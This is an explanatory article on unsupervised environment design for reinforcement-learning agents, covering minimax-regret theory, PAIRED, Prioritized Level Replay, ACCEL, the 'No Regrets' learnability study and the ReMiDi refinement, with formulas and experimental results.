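# FLAIR's work on unsupervised environment design and minimax-regret curricula

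## Minimax regret and the methods that train for it

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward in an environment that is usually simulated. Agents that practise on a narrow set of situations tend to fail in new ones, even when the change looks trivial to a person. Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a group of methods that address this by automating the choice of training situations. The developer specifies what can vary, such as where the walls of a maze stand or how slippery a floor is, and an algorithm picks the settings on which the agent practises, usually those where it falls furthest short of the best possible result. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the problem and first formalised it in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They also had a safety motive,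 because many risks of AI systems come from a system acting unexpectedly in a situation its designer had not considered, and a search for hard training cases might reveal some of these before deployment.

FLAIR, the Foerster Lab for AI Research, was Jakob Foerster's group in the Department of Engineering Science at Oxford. Foerster joined the department in autumn 2021 from Facebook AI Research (FAIR), according to the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster*. The University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call* reports that in 2026 FLAIR and four other groups from Oxford, University College London (UCL) and Imperial College London became a single laboratory, BOLD, with Foerster as founding director. The theory of unsupervised environment design and most of its standard methods date from 2020 to 2022 and came largely from Berkeley,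 UCL and FAIR. FLAIR's main contributions built on them or tested them.

### Levels, policies and regret

A level is one fully specified configuration of an environment: one maze, say, with every wall, the start and the goal in place. Leave some of those details open and the result is an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP. The name is more forbidding than the idea. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only some of the state, such as the few squares in front of it, and "underspecified" means that some parameters are still free. In symbols,

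$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, O, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{I}, \gamma, \Theta)$$

S, A and O are the sets of possible states, actions and observations. 𝒯 gives the probabilities of the next state, ℐ gives what the agent observes in each state, and ℛ gives the reward. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Θ is the set of free parameters, and choosing one θ from it fixes a level. Dennis and colleagues let θ change at every time step, which allows for an adversary that keeps pushing on a robot's joints. Later papers mostly keep θ constant for the whole episode.

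A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. Its return on a level is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects there, and its expected return is the average over many attempts:

$$V^{\theta}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_{t}\right]$$

Regret is the best expected return that any policy could achieve on the level, minus the agent's own:

$$\mathrm{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V^{\theta}(\pi') - V^{\theta}(\pi)$$

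The comparison policy π′ may be a specialist in that one level, whereas the agent has to use the same π everywhere. A minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathrm{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi)$$

Take three levels on which success pays 1 and failure pays 0, so that expected return is just the success rate.

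| | Easy level | Hard level | Impossible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Best achievable | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |

Domain randomisation (DR), the simplest approach, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, without favouring any of the three. An adversary that minimises the agent's return picks the impossible level, where every attempt ends the same way and the agent learns nothing. An adversary that maximises regret picks the hard one. Suppose practice then raises the agent's success rate on the hard level to 0.95. Regret there drops to 0.05, so the easy level now has the highest regret, at 0.1, and the adversary switches to it. This produces a curriculum without anyone ranking the levels by difficulty.

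The trouble with minimising return also appears in practice. Dennis and colleagues let an adversary apply forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and raised the limit on those forces over 300 training iterations. Once the return-minimising adversary could use full force, it drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. The regret-maximising adversary kept the task feasible.

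Dennis and colleagues trace all three rules to decision theory: Laplace's principle of insufficient reason (treat every case as equally likely), Wald's maximin (make the worst outcome as good as possible) and Savage's minimax regret of 1951. Two examples in their appendix show how the rules differ. In the first, policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin selects A because its worst score is 0, against −1 for B. Minimax regret selects B because its largest regret is 1, against 100 for A. In the second example, a safe policy scores 75 on each of five levels, and each of five gambling policies scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth. Each gambling policy averages 80, so DR selects one of them. Reweighting the levels does not help, because under any fixed distribution at least one gambling policy still averages 80 or more. Minimax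 regret selects the safe policy because its largest regret is 25, against 100 for each gambling policy.

That second result holds only if the agent commits to one of the six policies. An agent that chose a gambler at random before each episode would average 80 on every level, so its regret would be only 20. Minimax regret would then favour it over the safe policy, even though it fails one time in five.

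### What the argument assumes

The case for training on high-regret levels rests on a theorem about a zero-sum game in which the agent picks a policy, the adversary picks levels, and the adversary's payoff is the agent's regret. Dennis and colleagues proved that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the agent follows a minimax-regret policy.

The reasoning is short. Call the equilibrium policy π\*, the adversary's mixture of levels Λ\*, and the regret between them v. No level can give π\* a regret above v, or the adversary would switch to that level. No other policy can average less than v on Λ\*, or the agent would switch to that policy. So any rival policy averages at least v on those levels and must have regret of at least v on one of them:

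$$\max_{\theta} \mathrm{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^{*}) = v \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda^{*}}\left[\mathrm{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi)\right] \le \max_{\theta} \mathrm{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi)$$

The theorem's first premise is that every step uses true regret. Computing regret exactly requires the best return on each level, which is rarely available, so practical methods use an estimate instead. An adversary that maximises a bad estimate is playing a different game, and the theorem doesn't cover that game's outcome.

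The theorem also applies only at equilibrium, and it gives no reason to expect that training will reach one. Dennis and colleagues noted that learning with several agents may never converge. Neural networks trained by small successive updates can cycle, or settle where an improvement exists but neither side finds it.

The maximum is taken only over the level space Θ, so the guarantee covers a level met in deployment only if the developer's free parameters could have produced it. For example, an agent that has minimax regret over mazes with up to 60 blocks has no such guarantee on mazes with moving doors.

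If the first two premises hold, no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret over Θ. If the third also holds, that bound applies to the levels the agent will actually meet. The premises do not guarantee that the regret is small, because levels that look alike to the agent but need different actions can make some regret unavoidable. They also do not guarantee that the agent does well on average.

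Papers in the field often make a stronger claim. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, wrote that an agent at equilibrium "would be capable of solving all solvable environments". Dennis and colleagues proved something close to this, but under further conditions. Some single policy must exist that succeeds on every level where success is possible. And returns must fall into two bands, success and failure, with a gap between the bands wider than either band:

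$$S_{\max} - S_{\min} < S_{\min} - F_{\max} \quad \text{and} \quad F_{\max} - F_{\min} < S_{\min} - F_{\max}$$

The policy that always succeeds then has regret smaller than the gap on every level. A policy that fails a solvable level has regret on that level at least as large as the gap, so it cannot be the minimax choice.

The gap condition is easy to violate. In the mazes that Dennis and colleagues used, the standard reward for reaching the goal at step M of a possible T is 1 − 0.9(M/T), and failure earns 0. Successes therefore earn between 0.1 and nearly 1, a range of almost 0.9, but the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than failure, so the theorem does not apply. Minimax regret could in principle favour an agent that gives up on a very long maze, where even the best policy earns little, if that made it faster on short ones. A flat reward of 1 for success would satisfy the condition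 but remove the incentive to finish quickly.

### PAIRED

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). Jaques was at Google Brain and the other authors were at Berkeley. Since the best return on a level is unknown, PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses its return instead. The agent of interest is called the protagonist, and a third network, the adversary, builds the levels.

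In the maze version, the adversary starts from an empty grid. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks one at a time. The protagonist and antagonist each play the finished maze several times, and the algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average. The adversary and the antagonist then update to raise this estimate, and the protagonist updates to lower it. On an impossible maze, both agents score zero and the adversary gets no reward. Because faster solutions score higher, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, which keeps the difficulty just above what the protagonist can handle.

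A weak antagonist makes the regret estimate too low. If the antagonist solved the hard level in the earlier example only half the time, the difference in average returns would be 0.2, while the true regret is 0.7. The equilibrium theorem for PAIRED therefore requires the antagonist and adversary to form a joint best response to the protagonist, as if they were one player. Without that coordination, Dennis and colleagues could show only that a protagonist at equilibrium does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

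PAIRED's results looked strong in 2020. On a hand-designed labyrinth that no agent had seen in training, its agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with a return-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained with domain randomisation. On a second, harder maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials each.

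### Prioritized Level Replay and the two usual scores

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, working at FAIR and UCL, took a route that needs no trained adversary. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) lets a random generator propose levels and concentrates on choosing which of them to play again. Before each episode it decides at random whether to try a new level or replay an old one. After the episode it gives the level a score, and it picks replays with probability

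$$P(\theta_i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{h(S_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j h(S_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

The first term gives more weight to levels with high scores. S_i is the level's score, h(S_i) is one divided by its rank, and β sets how sharply rank matters. With three stored levels and β = 1, the top level gets about 55% of this term, the next 27% and the last 18%. The second term gives more weight to levels that haven't been played recently, because their scores were measured on an earlier version of the agent and need updating. Here c is the number of episodes so far, and C_i is the episode in which the level was last played.

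PLR originally scored levels by the average size of the errors in the agent's value function V, its running prediction of the return still to come, and not by an estimate of regret. Jiang and his co-authors reasoned that these errors would be largest on levels at the edge of the agent's ability, where results are changing. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 procedurally generated video games, PLR improved performance on unseen levels in 10 games.

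The link to minimax regret came a year later, when Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, joined the Berkeley and London lines of work. Foerster was a co-author, and the paper lists him at FAIR. They replaced the original score with two estimates of regret that have been standard since. Positive value loss (PVL) is

$$\mathrm{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max(G_t, 0)$$

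$$G_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \dots + (\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}\,\delta_T, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

Each δ is the surprise at one step: the reward received plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. G_t adds up the surprises from step t onwards, with λ controlling how quickly later ones fade. PVL keeps only the positive totals, so it measures how far an episode beat the agent's own forecast. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is

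$$\mathrm{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\right)$$

where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever obtained on that level. It measures how far the current forecast lies below the best past result.

Neither PVL nor MaxMC is the same as regret, as the hard level from the earlier example shows. With no discounting and λ set to 1, if the agent forecasts 0.3 throughout each episode, it beats the forecast by 0.7 in the three episodes out of ten that it solves, so PVL averages about 0.21. MaxMC gives the true regret, 0.7, provided the agent has solved the level at least once. On a solvable level that the agent has never solved and expects to fail, both scores are near zero while true regret is 1, and neither distinguishes such a level from an impossible one. Any error in V also affects both scores. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) later found in *No Regrets*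 that the two scores did not track regret in practice.

### Robust PLR and ACCEL

Ordinary PLR updates the agent on every level it plays, including new random ones. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues showed that this weakens the minimax-regret guarantee. If replay happens with probability p and returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the optimum by as much as 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p). For returns between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.2 at a replay rate of 0.9 and 1 at a replay rate of 0.5. Regret cannot exceed 1 in this case, so the second bound guarantees nothing.

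Robust PLR updates the policy only on replayed levels. The agent plays each new random level so that the algorithm can score it, and high-scoring levels enter a fixed-size level buffer for replay. The agent learns from less data, but at equilibrium, if the score is true regret, it follows a minimax-regret policy.

In maze experiments, both versions of PLR outperformed PAIRED well before 250 million training steps, although PAIRED had trained for 3 billion. In a car-racing simulator, Robust PLR beat ordinary PLR on replicas of 20 Formula One tracks with half as many policy updates. PAIRED did badly there because its adversary found simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist, and the protagonist got worse. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that they had no guarantee of convergence to equilibrium and that replay depends entirely on the levels the generator produces.

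ACCEL, from Parker-Holder and colleagues at Meta, Oxford, UCL and Berkeley, changes how levels are generated, because random sampling seldom produces usefully hard levels in a large design space. It keeps the buffer and scoring of Robust PLR, but after the agent trains on a replayed level, the algorithm makes a few random edits to that level, adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. The agent then plays the edited level without learning from it, and the level joins the buffer if its PVL score is high enough. Mazes begin as empty rooms and grow more complex as edits accumulate.

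This works if levels a few edits apart have similar regret, which Parker-Holder and colleagues stated as their key assumption. The assumption cannot hold everywhere, because one misplaced block can seal off a goal and send regret from high to zero, but the scoring step should discard most such levels. In mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far bigger than any in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and Robust PLR's 25%, while the other methods failed. On a two-legged walking task, ACCEL reached about 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times the figure for Robust PLR.

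*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that changes to PAIRED's training, including bonuses for more random behaviour, brought it level with the replay methods. PLR is still in use, though, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes PVL and MaxMC as PLR's typical scores.

None of the four papers that introduced these methods came from DeepMind, though two researchers' ties to it could suggest otherwise. Foerster interned there during his doctorate, and Minqi Jiang, first author of both PLR papers, moved to Google DeepMind after finishing his, according to an alumni list of the UCL DARK Lab.

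UED research sped up with the adoption of JAX, a Python library that runs numerical code, including simulated environments, directly on graphics processors and similar chips. Many copies of an environment can run in parallel, so each step of experience takes very little time. UED experiments had often taken several weeks. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) reported speed-ups of more than 120 times over earlier code with *minimax*, a JAX library from Meta, Berkeley and UCL. FLAIR's own library, *JaxUED* (2024), followed within months. These speeds made it practical for a university lab to run an agent on thousands of levels, measure how often it solved each one, and so check what kinds of levels the scores were selecting.

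## Regret estimates and learnability in the "No Regrets" study

Rutherford and colleagues, all at Oxford, made that check in 2024 to explain a puzzling result from JaxNav, a robot-navigation simulator they had built. When four robots shared a map, PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomisation, although in theory practising on high-regret levels should make an agent more robust. Either regret was a poor guide to what an agent should practise, or PVL and MaxMC estimated it poorly.

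A JaxNav level is an 11 by 11 metre map with a start, a goal and walls covering up to 60% of the area. The robot is half a metre wide. It senses its own speed, the direction of the goal and the distance to obstacles up to 6 metres away, and it sets its forward and turning speeds ten times a second. It earns 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 4 for a collision, with small rewards for getting closer to the goal and small penalties for taking time and for moving close to walls. The robot has to find its way, as in the grid mazes that most UED papers use, but it also has to steer.

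### What the scores were selecting

The researchers took their best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC and ran it on random JaxNav levels. They then assembled 2,500 of these levels in ten equal bins by success rate, from levels the agent almost never solved to levels it almost always solved. Finally, they ran the agent on every level again and compared its success rate on each level with that level's scores.

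Both scores rose with success rate, with a linear correlation of 0.61 for MaxMC and 0.51 for PVL. On a solvable pass-or-fail level, the best achievable success rate is normally 1, so an agent with success rate p has a regret of about 1 − p. A score that rises with success therefore tends to fall as regret rises, which is the opposite of what PLR needs. MaxMC also failed to distinguish the levels that the agent solved only sometimes, and PVL distinguished them only weakly, because many mastered levels scored just as high.

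Rutherford and colleagues suspected that the problem was the agent's value function, whose predictions are used to compute both scores. A robot that sees only 6 metres cannot tell an easy map from a hard one if they differ only beyond that range, so its predictions are often wrong.

Extending the earlier hard-level example, in which the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, shows how this could produce the pattern they found. If the agent forecasts a return of v throughout each episode, PVL averages p(1 − v). If the forecast is accurate, v equals p and PVL is p(1 − p), which is zero on a mastered level. But if the agent cannot tell levels apart and forecasts the same v on all of them, PVL is proportional to the success rate p. MaxMC becomes 1 − v on every level the agent has solved at least once, so a mastered level scores as high as one it solves one time in ten.

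In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) add that both scores stay low on impossible levels only because they favour high returns, and that this also biases them towards levels the agent already solves. They propose a new regret estimate, MNA, to correct this bias.

The correlations come from one trained agent in one environment, and the explanation about value estimates remained a hypothesis. As a second, broader piece of evidence, the researchers measured how often the agent solved the levels in each method's buffer throughout training, in three runs per method. Learnability in the table below is p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate, and is at most 0.25.

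| Levels | Mean success | Median success | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by PLR with PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Kept by PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Kept by ACCEL with PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Kept by ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| All random levels sampled by SFL | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Selected by SFL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

Random levels have a median success rate of 0.99 but a mean of only 0.69, so the agent solves most of them nearly every time and most of the rest almost never. PLR's buffers have a higher mean, which suggests that its scores filter out many of the levels the agent almost never solves. But the share of levels that the agent solves only sometimes is hardly higher in the buffers than among random levels. The 50 highest-scoring levels in the buffer also had low learnability.

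Timing may explain part of the contrast with SFL. PLR can keep a level long after the agent has learned it, so a high success rate in its buffer partly reflects successful training, whereas SFL replaces its whole buffer at short intervals. This difference doesn't affect the 2,500-level test, which compared scores and success rates for a single fixed agent.

### Learnability

Training on levels of intermediate difficulty predates this study. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots on goals that the current policy reached between 10% and 90% of the time. They set the lower bound because an agent rewarded only at the goal learns nothing from a goal it never reaches, and the upper bound to stop it from returning to goals it had mastered. All goals within these bounds counted equally, and moving the bounds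 made little difference.

Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the band with a formula: the agent's success rate p multiplied by p\* − p, where p\* is the best success rate that any policy could reach. The second factor is the agent's regret, so the formula is regret weighted by the chance of success. They derived it from a very simple learner. The agent chooses between two actions, only one of which can lead to the goal, and that action works with probability p\*. If the agent picks it with probability q, then p = qp\*. The learning algorithm, REINFORCE, changes the policy only when a reward arrives, so this agent learns only from its successes. Each success shifts the policy by an amount proportional to 1 − q, because an agent that already picks the right action nearly every time has little left to correct. Expected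 progress is the chance of a success times the size of the shift:

$$C = 2\eta\, p\left(1 - \frac{p}{p^{*}}\right)$$

Here η is the learning rate. When p\* is 1, C is proportional to p(1 − p), which Rutherford and colleagues adopted as learnability. They similarly interpret p as the chance of a useful experience and 1 − p as the room for improvement. The product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is on a level.

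The derivation does not fully justify its use in UED. Tzannetos and colleagues assumed that practice on one task doesn't affect performance on any other, whereas UED relies on practice carrying over to levels the agent has never seen. They also aimed for good average performance over a fixed pool of tasks, while UED aims for good performance in the worst case.

Learnability and regret disagree most on the levels an agent nearly always fails:

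| Level | Success rate p | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solvable, rarely solved | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Solvable, solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solvable, nearly mastered | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Leaving aside levels the agent never solves, an adversary that maximises true regret would choose the level with a success rate of 0.02, whereas learnability ranks that level below the one with a success rate of 0.9. Learnability is practical because it needs only the agent's success rate. Impossible levels and solvable levels that the agent never solves both score zero, so the method doesn't have to distinguish them. However, the equilibrium theorem no longer applies. If the agent fails a solvable level every time, that level's score stays at zero, and any improvement on it has to come from training on other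 levels.

### Sampling For Learnability

Sampling For Learnability (SFL) puts the score to work in a short loop. With the settings used for JaxNav, it runs as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels.
2. Run the current agent on each for 2,000 time steps, without training it, and record the success rate p.
3. Rank the levels by p(1 − p) and keep the top 100 as the buffer.
4. Train the agent for 50 updates, each on 256 levels drawn at random from the buffer.
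5. Discard the buffer and start again.

In Minigrid, the standard grid-maze environment, the researchers sampled 25,000 levels, kept 1,000 and rebuilt the buffer every 100 updates. Half of the Minigrid training levels were new random levels.

Measuring takes more simulated steps than training. In single-agent JaxNav, each new buffer requires 10 million steps, and the 50 updates that follow use about 6.6 million. In Minigrid, measuring takes more than seven times as many steps as training. Measuring was still faster, taking about 2 seconds per cycle against 35 for training, because the program computes no gradients during measurement and can run up to 25,000 levels in parallel. A full single-agent JaxNav run took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with ACCEL and 84 with Robust PLR, and the researchers gave SFL slightly fewer updates so that it used no more time than ACCEL.

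The later paper *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses SFL's learnability score, and *DiscoGen* (2026), a generator of algorithm-discovery tasks, builds its UED tasks on SFL's code.

### Testing on each agent's worst levels

UED papers had usually tested agents on a few hand-drawn mazes. Rutherford and colleagues objected that such mazes are arbitrary and do not test the field's central claim, which concerns the worst solvable case. Their evaluation, based on a measure of financial risk called conditional value at risk (CVaR), samples 10,000 random levels known to be solvable and runs the trained agent ten times on each. It then reruns the agent on the a% of levels where the agent did worst and reports the average success rate from the new runs. At a = 1 these are the agent's 100 worst levels, and at a = 100 the result is ordinary average success.

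The second run matters because some levels land in the worst group through bad luck. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) give the example of 2,000 levels that an agent attempts four times each and solves exactly half the time. If the same attempts are used to both select and score the levels, the worst quarter appears to have a success rate of 0.19.

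On pass-or-fail levels, a low CVaR score means high regret on the selected levels, so CVaR comes close to measuring what minimax regret is supposed to control. However, it covers only levels the random generator is likely to produce.

SFL had the best CVaR results of the practical methods in all four settings. The researchers also measured how often each method solved each of the 10,000 levels, averaging over training runs. The next table gives the number of levels each method solved at least 90% of the time.

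| | JaxNav, one robot | JaxNav, four robots | Minigrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFL | 9,797 | 8,284 | 9,864 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 9,625 | 6,843 | 9,820 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 9,459 | 4,943 | 9,836 |
| DR | 9,386 | 7,096 | 9,643 |
| Oracle regret | 9,835 | not measured | not measured |

With one robot, every method solved roughly 96% to 99% of attempts, but DR's agents almost always failed on 179 of the 10,000 levels, compared with 28 for SFL's. With four robots, the methods differed widely, and DR did better than both PLR and ACCEL. In Minigrid, every method averaged above 99%, and most did equally well on the hand-drawn mazes. SFL was clearly better only on the worst levels, and that advantage disappeared when the researchers halved the maximum number of walls.

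The fourth setting, XLand-Minigrid, draws from three million small tasks with different rules, and the agent has to learn from experience what each one requires. SFL beat PLR and DR with the same computing time, although every method had a low success rate, about a quarter or less. ACCEL could not be tested because the tasks come from a ready-made list that it cannot edit.

The oracle-regret agent used SFL's procedure but ranked levels by 1 − p and sampled only levels known to be solvable, so its score was close to true regret. With one robot, it matched SFL on both the worst levels and a hand-designed test set. Training on regret can therefore work well when the regret is accurate, which implies that PLR's weaker results come from its regret estimates.

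The oracle sampled only solvable levels, an advantage no practical method has. When the researchers let it sample impossible levels too, it did badly because 1 − p is highest on those levels. JaxNav's rewards may also have suited the oracle. The robot gets a small reward for moving towards the goal, so it can learn something even from a level it never solves. In a task that rewards only success, a curriculum of levels the agent never solves could leave it with nothing to learn from.

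### Swapping the scores

SFL differs from PLR in its procedure as well as its score. It measures success afresh over many time steps and drops old levels at every cycle. To separate the effects of the score and the procedure, Rutherford and colleagues put PVL and MaxMC into SFL's procedure, and learnability into PLR and ACCEL. Learnability improved on MaxMC in PLR and ACCEL, so the score matters. The procedure matters too, because SFL with learnability beat every other combination in both JaxNav and Minigrid.

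"No Regrets" also tests other scoring curves, all zero at success rates of 0 and 1. A constant score for every level in between did worse than p(1 − p), but still beat all the earlier methods on single-agent JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of SFL's advantage therefore seems to come from removing levels the agent always or never solves, which is close to what Florensa and colleagues had done. A score that falls linearly as success rises, in effect regret with the never-solved levels removed, did about as well as learnability on JaxNav but poorly on XLand-Minigrid. A score that rises with success did poorly on JaxNav but about as well as learnability on XLand-Minigrid. The argument for p(1 − p) is that it did well in both environments, while each alternative did worse in at least one.

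Gilewicz and colleagues independently tested the same swap on five simulated four-legged robots, replacing PVL with learnability inside Robust PLR. On random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, the two scores gave results within 3 percentage points of each other for every robot. On types of terrain absent from training, learnability raised success from 37% to 45% for one robot and from 10% to 15% for another, with little change for the other three. Their value function received a scan of the ground that the policy did not, so its predictions could vary with the terrain. If PVL does badly because of poor predictions, replacing it should help less here, although the many other differences between walking robots and JaxNav could also explain the smaller gain.

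### Where the method stops working

The four-robot result is the largest in the study but the least tightly controlled. The researchers gave each method the same number of updates but not the same computing time. On the same type of graphics card, an SFL run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run about 18, so SFL had over a third more time. They had also tuned every method with one robot and reused those settings for four. The comparison overstates SFL's advantage for a fixed amount of computing time, though seven extra hours seem unlikely to close a gap of more than 3,000 levels.

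*TRACED* (2025) repeated the four-robot experiment with about a fifth of the updates. A new regret-based score did about as well as SFL and consistently better than Robust PLR. This is further evidence that a better regret estimate can compete with learnability.

The time needed to measure success depends heavily on the simulator. With a simulator much slower than JaxNav or Minigrid, or with a physical robot, the same measurements could take longer than the training. SFL also finds levels only by random sampling, and in a large design space, useful levels may be so rare that even 25,000 samples include few of them. Mead and colleagues later studied mazes of this kind, where only a few random layouts require the agent to fetch a key.

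Learnability is restricted most by the type of task, because it needs a clear pass or fail and a deterministic environment. If a level is decided by a coin toss that no policy can influence, the agent's success rate is 0.5 and the level's learnability is 0.25, the highest possible, so SFL would keep choosing the level even though the agent can learn nothing from it. The fuller formula from Tzannetos and colleagues scores this level zero, because p\* is also 0.5, but using it requires knowing the best achievable result, which is the same obstacle that led to estimates of regret. For tasks with graded outcomes, Rutherford and colleagues suggested replacing p(1 − p) with the variance of the agent's returns on a level, but chance would inflate that measure too.

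## Irreducible regret and convergence to equilibrium

In the "No Regrets" study, an agent trained on true regret did as well as SFL in JaxNav, so accurate regret can be a good guide to what an agent should practise. But it can be a very bad guide when levels that look alike need different actions. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) gave adversaries perfect regret in such environments, and the agents stopped learning long before they had learned everything they could.

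### Levels that look the same

Their main example is the T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left turn and a right turn. The goal lies round one corner, and the agent cannot see which. Reaching the goal pays +1 and turning the wrong way pays −1. The two versions are separate levels, and the best achievable return on each is 1. Because they look identical, the agent has to turn left with the same probability q in both:

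$$\mathrm{Regret}_{\text{left}} = 1 - \left(q - (1-q)\right) = 2(1-q), \qquad \mathrm{Regret}_{\text{right}} = 2q$$

An agent that always turns left has regret 0 on one level and 2 on the other. An agent that tosses a coin has regret 1 on both, and this regret is irreducible because no policy has a lower worst case.

Now suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns a reward of 0.9 and failing earns 0. Regret on these mazes is at most 0.9, so the adversary prefers a T-maze even to a maze the agent has never solved. At equilibrium it picks each T-maze half the time and never picks an ordinary maze. An agent that tosses a coin in T-mazes has a worst-case regret of 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze or none, so minimax regret ranks these two agents equally. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation.

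The success theorem of Dennis and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes that a single policy can succeed on every solvable level, and no policy can reliably succeed in both T-mazes.

Switching to learnability does not help either, because an agent that tosses a coin solves each T-maze half the time, which earns the highest possible score. The levels are deterministic and pass-or-fail, so they meet SFL's requirements. Even the fuller formula from Tzannetos and colleagues gives the T-mazes a high score, because a policy that specialises in one of them always solves it.

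### Refining the game

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP), keeps the coin toss and goes on to the other levels. It relies on the idea of a trajectory, the record of what the agent has observed and done so far in an episode. The procedure is a sequence of games:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax-regret game.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour on every trajectory that can occur when it plays the levels the adversary picked.
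3. Remove those levels and find an equilibrium on the remaining ones, letting the agent change its behaviour only on other trajectories.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until adversaries have picked every level.

In the example, the first game fixes the agent's policy in T-mazes, which is to choose a direction by coin toss. Ordinary mazes look different from T-mazes, so the agent is free to learn them in the second game. If an ordinary maze began with the same view as a T-maze, the agent would have to keep choosing by coin toss until it saw something that doesn't appear in T-mazes.

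The refinement theorem guarantees that the agent still has the smallest possible worst-case regret over all levels after each round. Its regret on levels from earlier rounds stays the same. Its worst-case regret on the remaining levels does not rise, because the agent can always keep its old policy. The theorem does not guarantee that regret on the remaining levels will fall or reach the lowest value those levels allow, since the fixed behaviour may prevent this.

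Letting the agent recompute minimax regret from what it has seen so far can increase its regret, as Beukman and colleagues show with a bet. The agent is in level A or level B, sees a signal that is right 99% of the time, and bets $100 on which level it is in. If it follows the signal, it wins $98 on average in either level. An agent that knew the level would win $100, so the regret is 2. But if the agent recomputes after seeing the signal, both levels are still possible, and minimax regret does not depend on how strongly the signal favours one of them. The agent therefore tosses a coin, wins nothing on average and has a regret of 100. BLP avoids this by never changing behaviour that an earlier round has settled.

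### ReMiDi

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) approximates BLP. It trains with Robust PLR for a fixed number of updates, which is assumed to be enough to reach equilibrium, then starts a new round with a new level buffer. Before adding a level, it repeats the agent's actions on the levels in earlier buffers and compares what the agent would have seen. ReMiDi rejects the new level if it looks the same as an old one throughout. If the two differ at some point, ReMiDi can add the level, but trains the agent only on the parts it can tell apart from earlier levels. Every round uses the same network, so later training can still disturb behaviour that should stay fixed. In theory there may be as many rounds as levels, but the larger experiments used two to four.

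In the maze experiment, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes. Robust PLR soon trained almost entirely on them and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi moved on to other levels and did better. In a second experiment, the adversary could blindfold the agent by blanking out its observations. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels, yet its agent still solved many of the test mazes, so stagnation does not always prevent useful learning. ReMiDi again did better.

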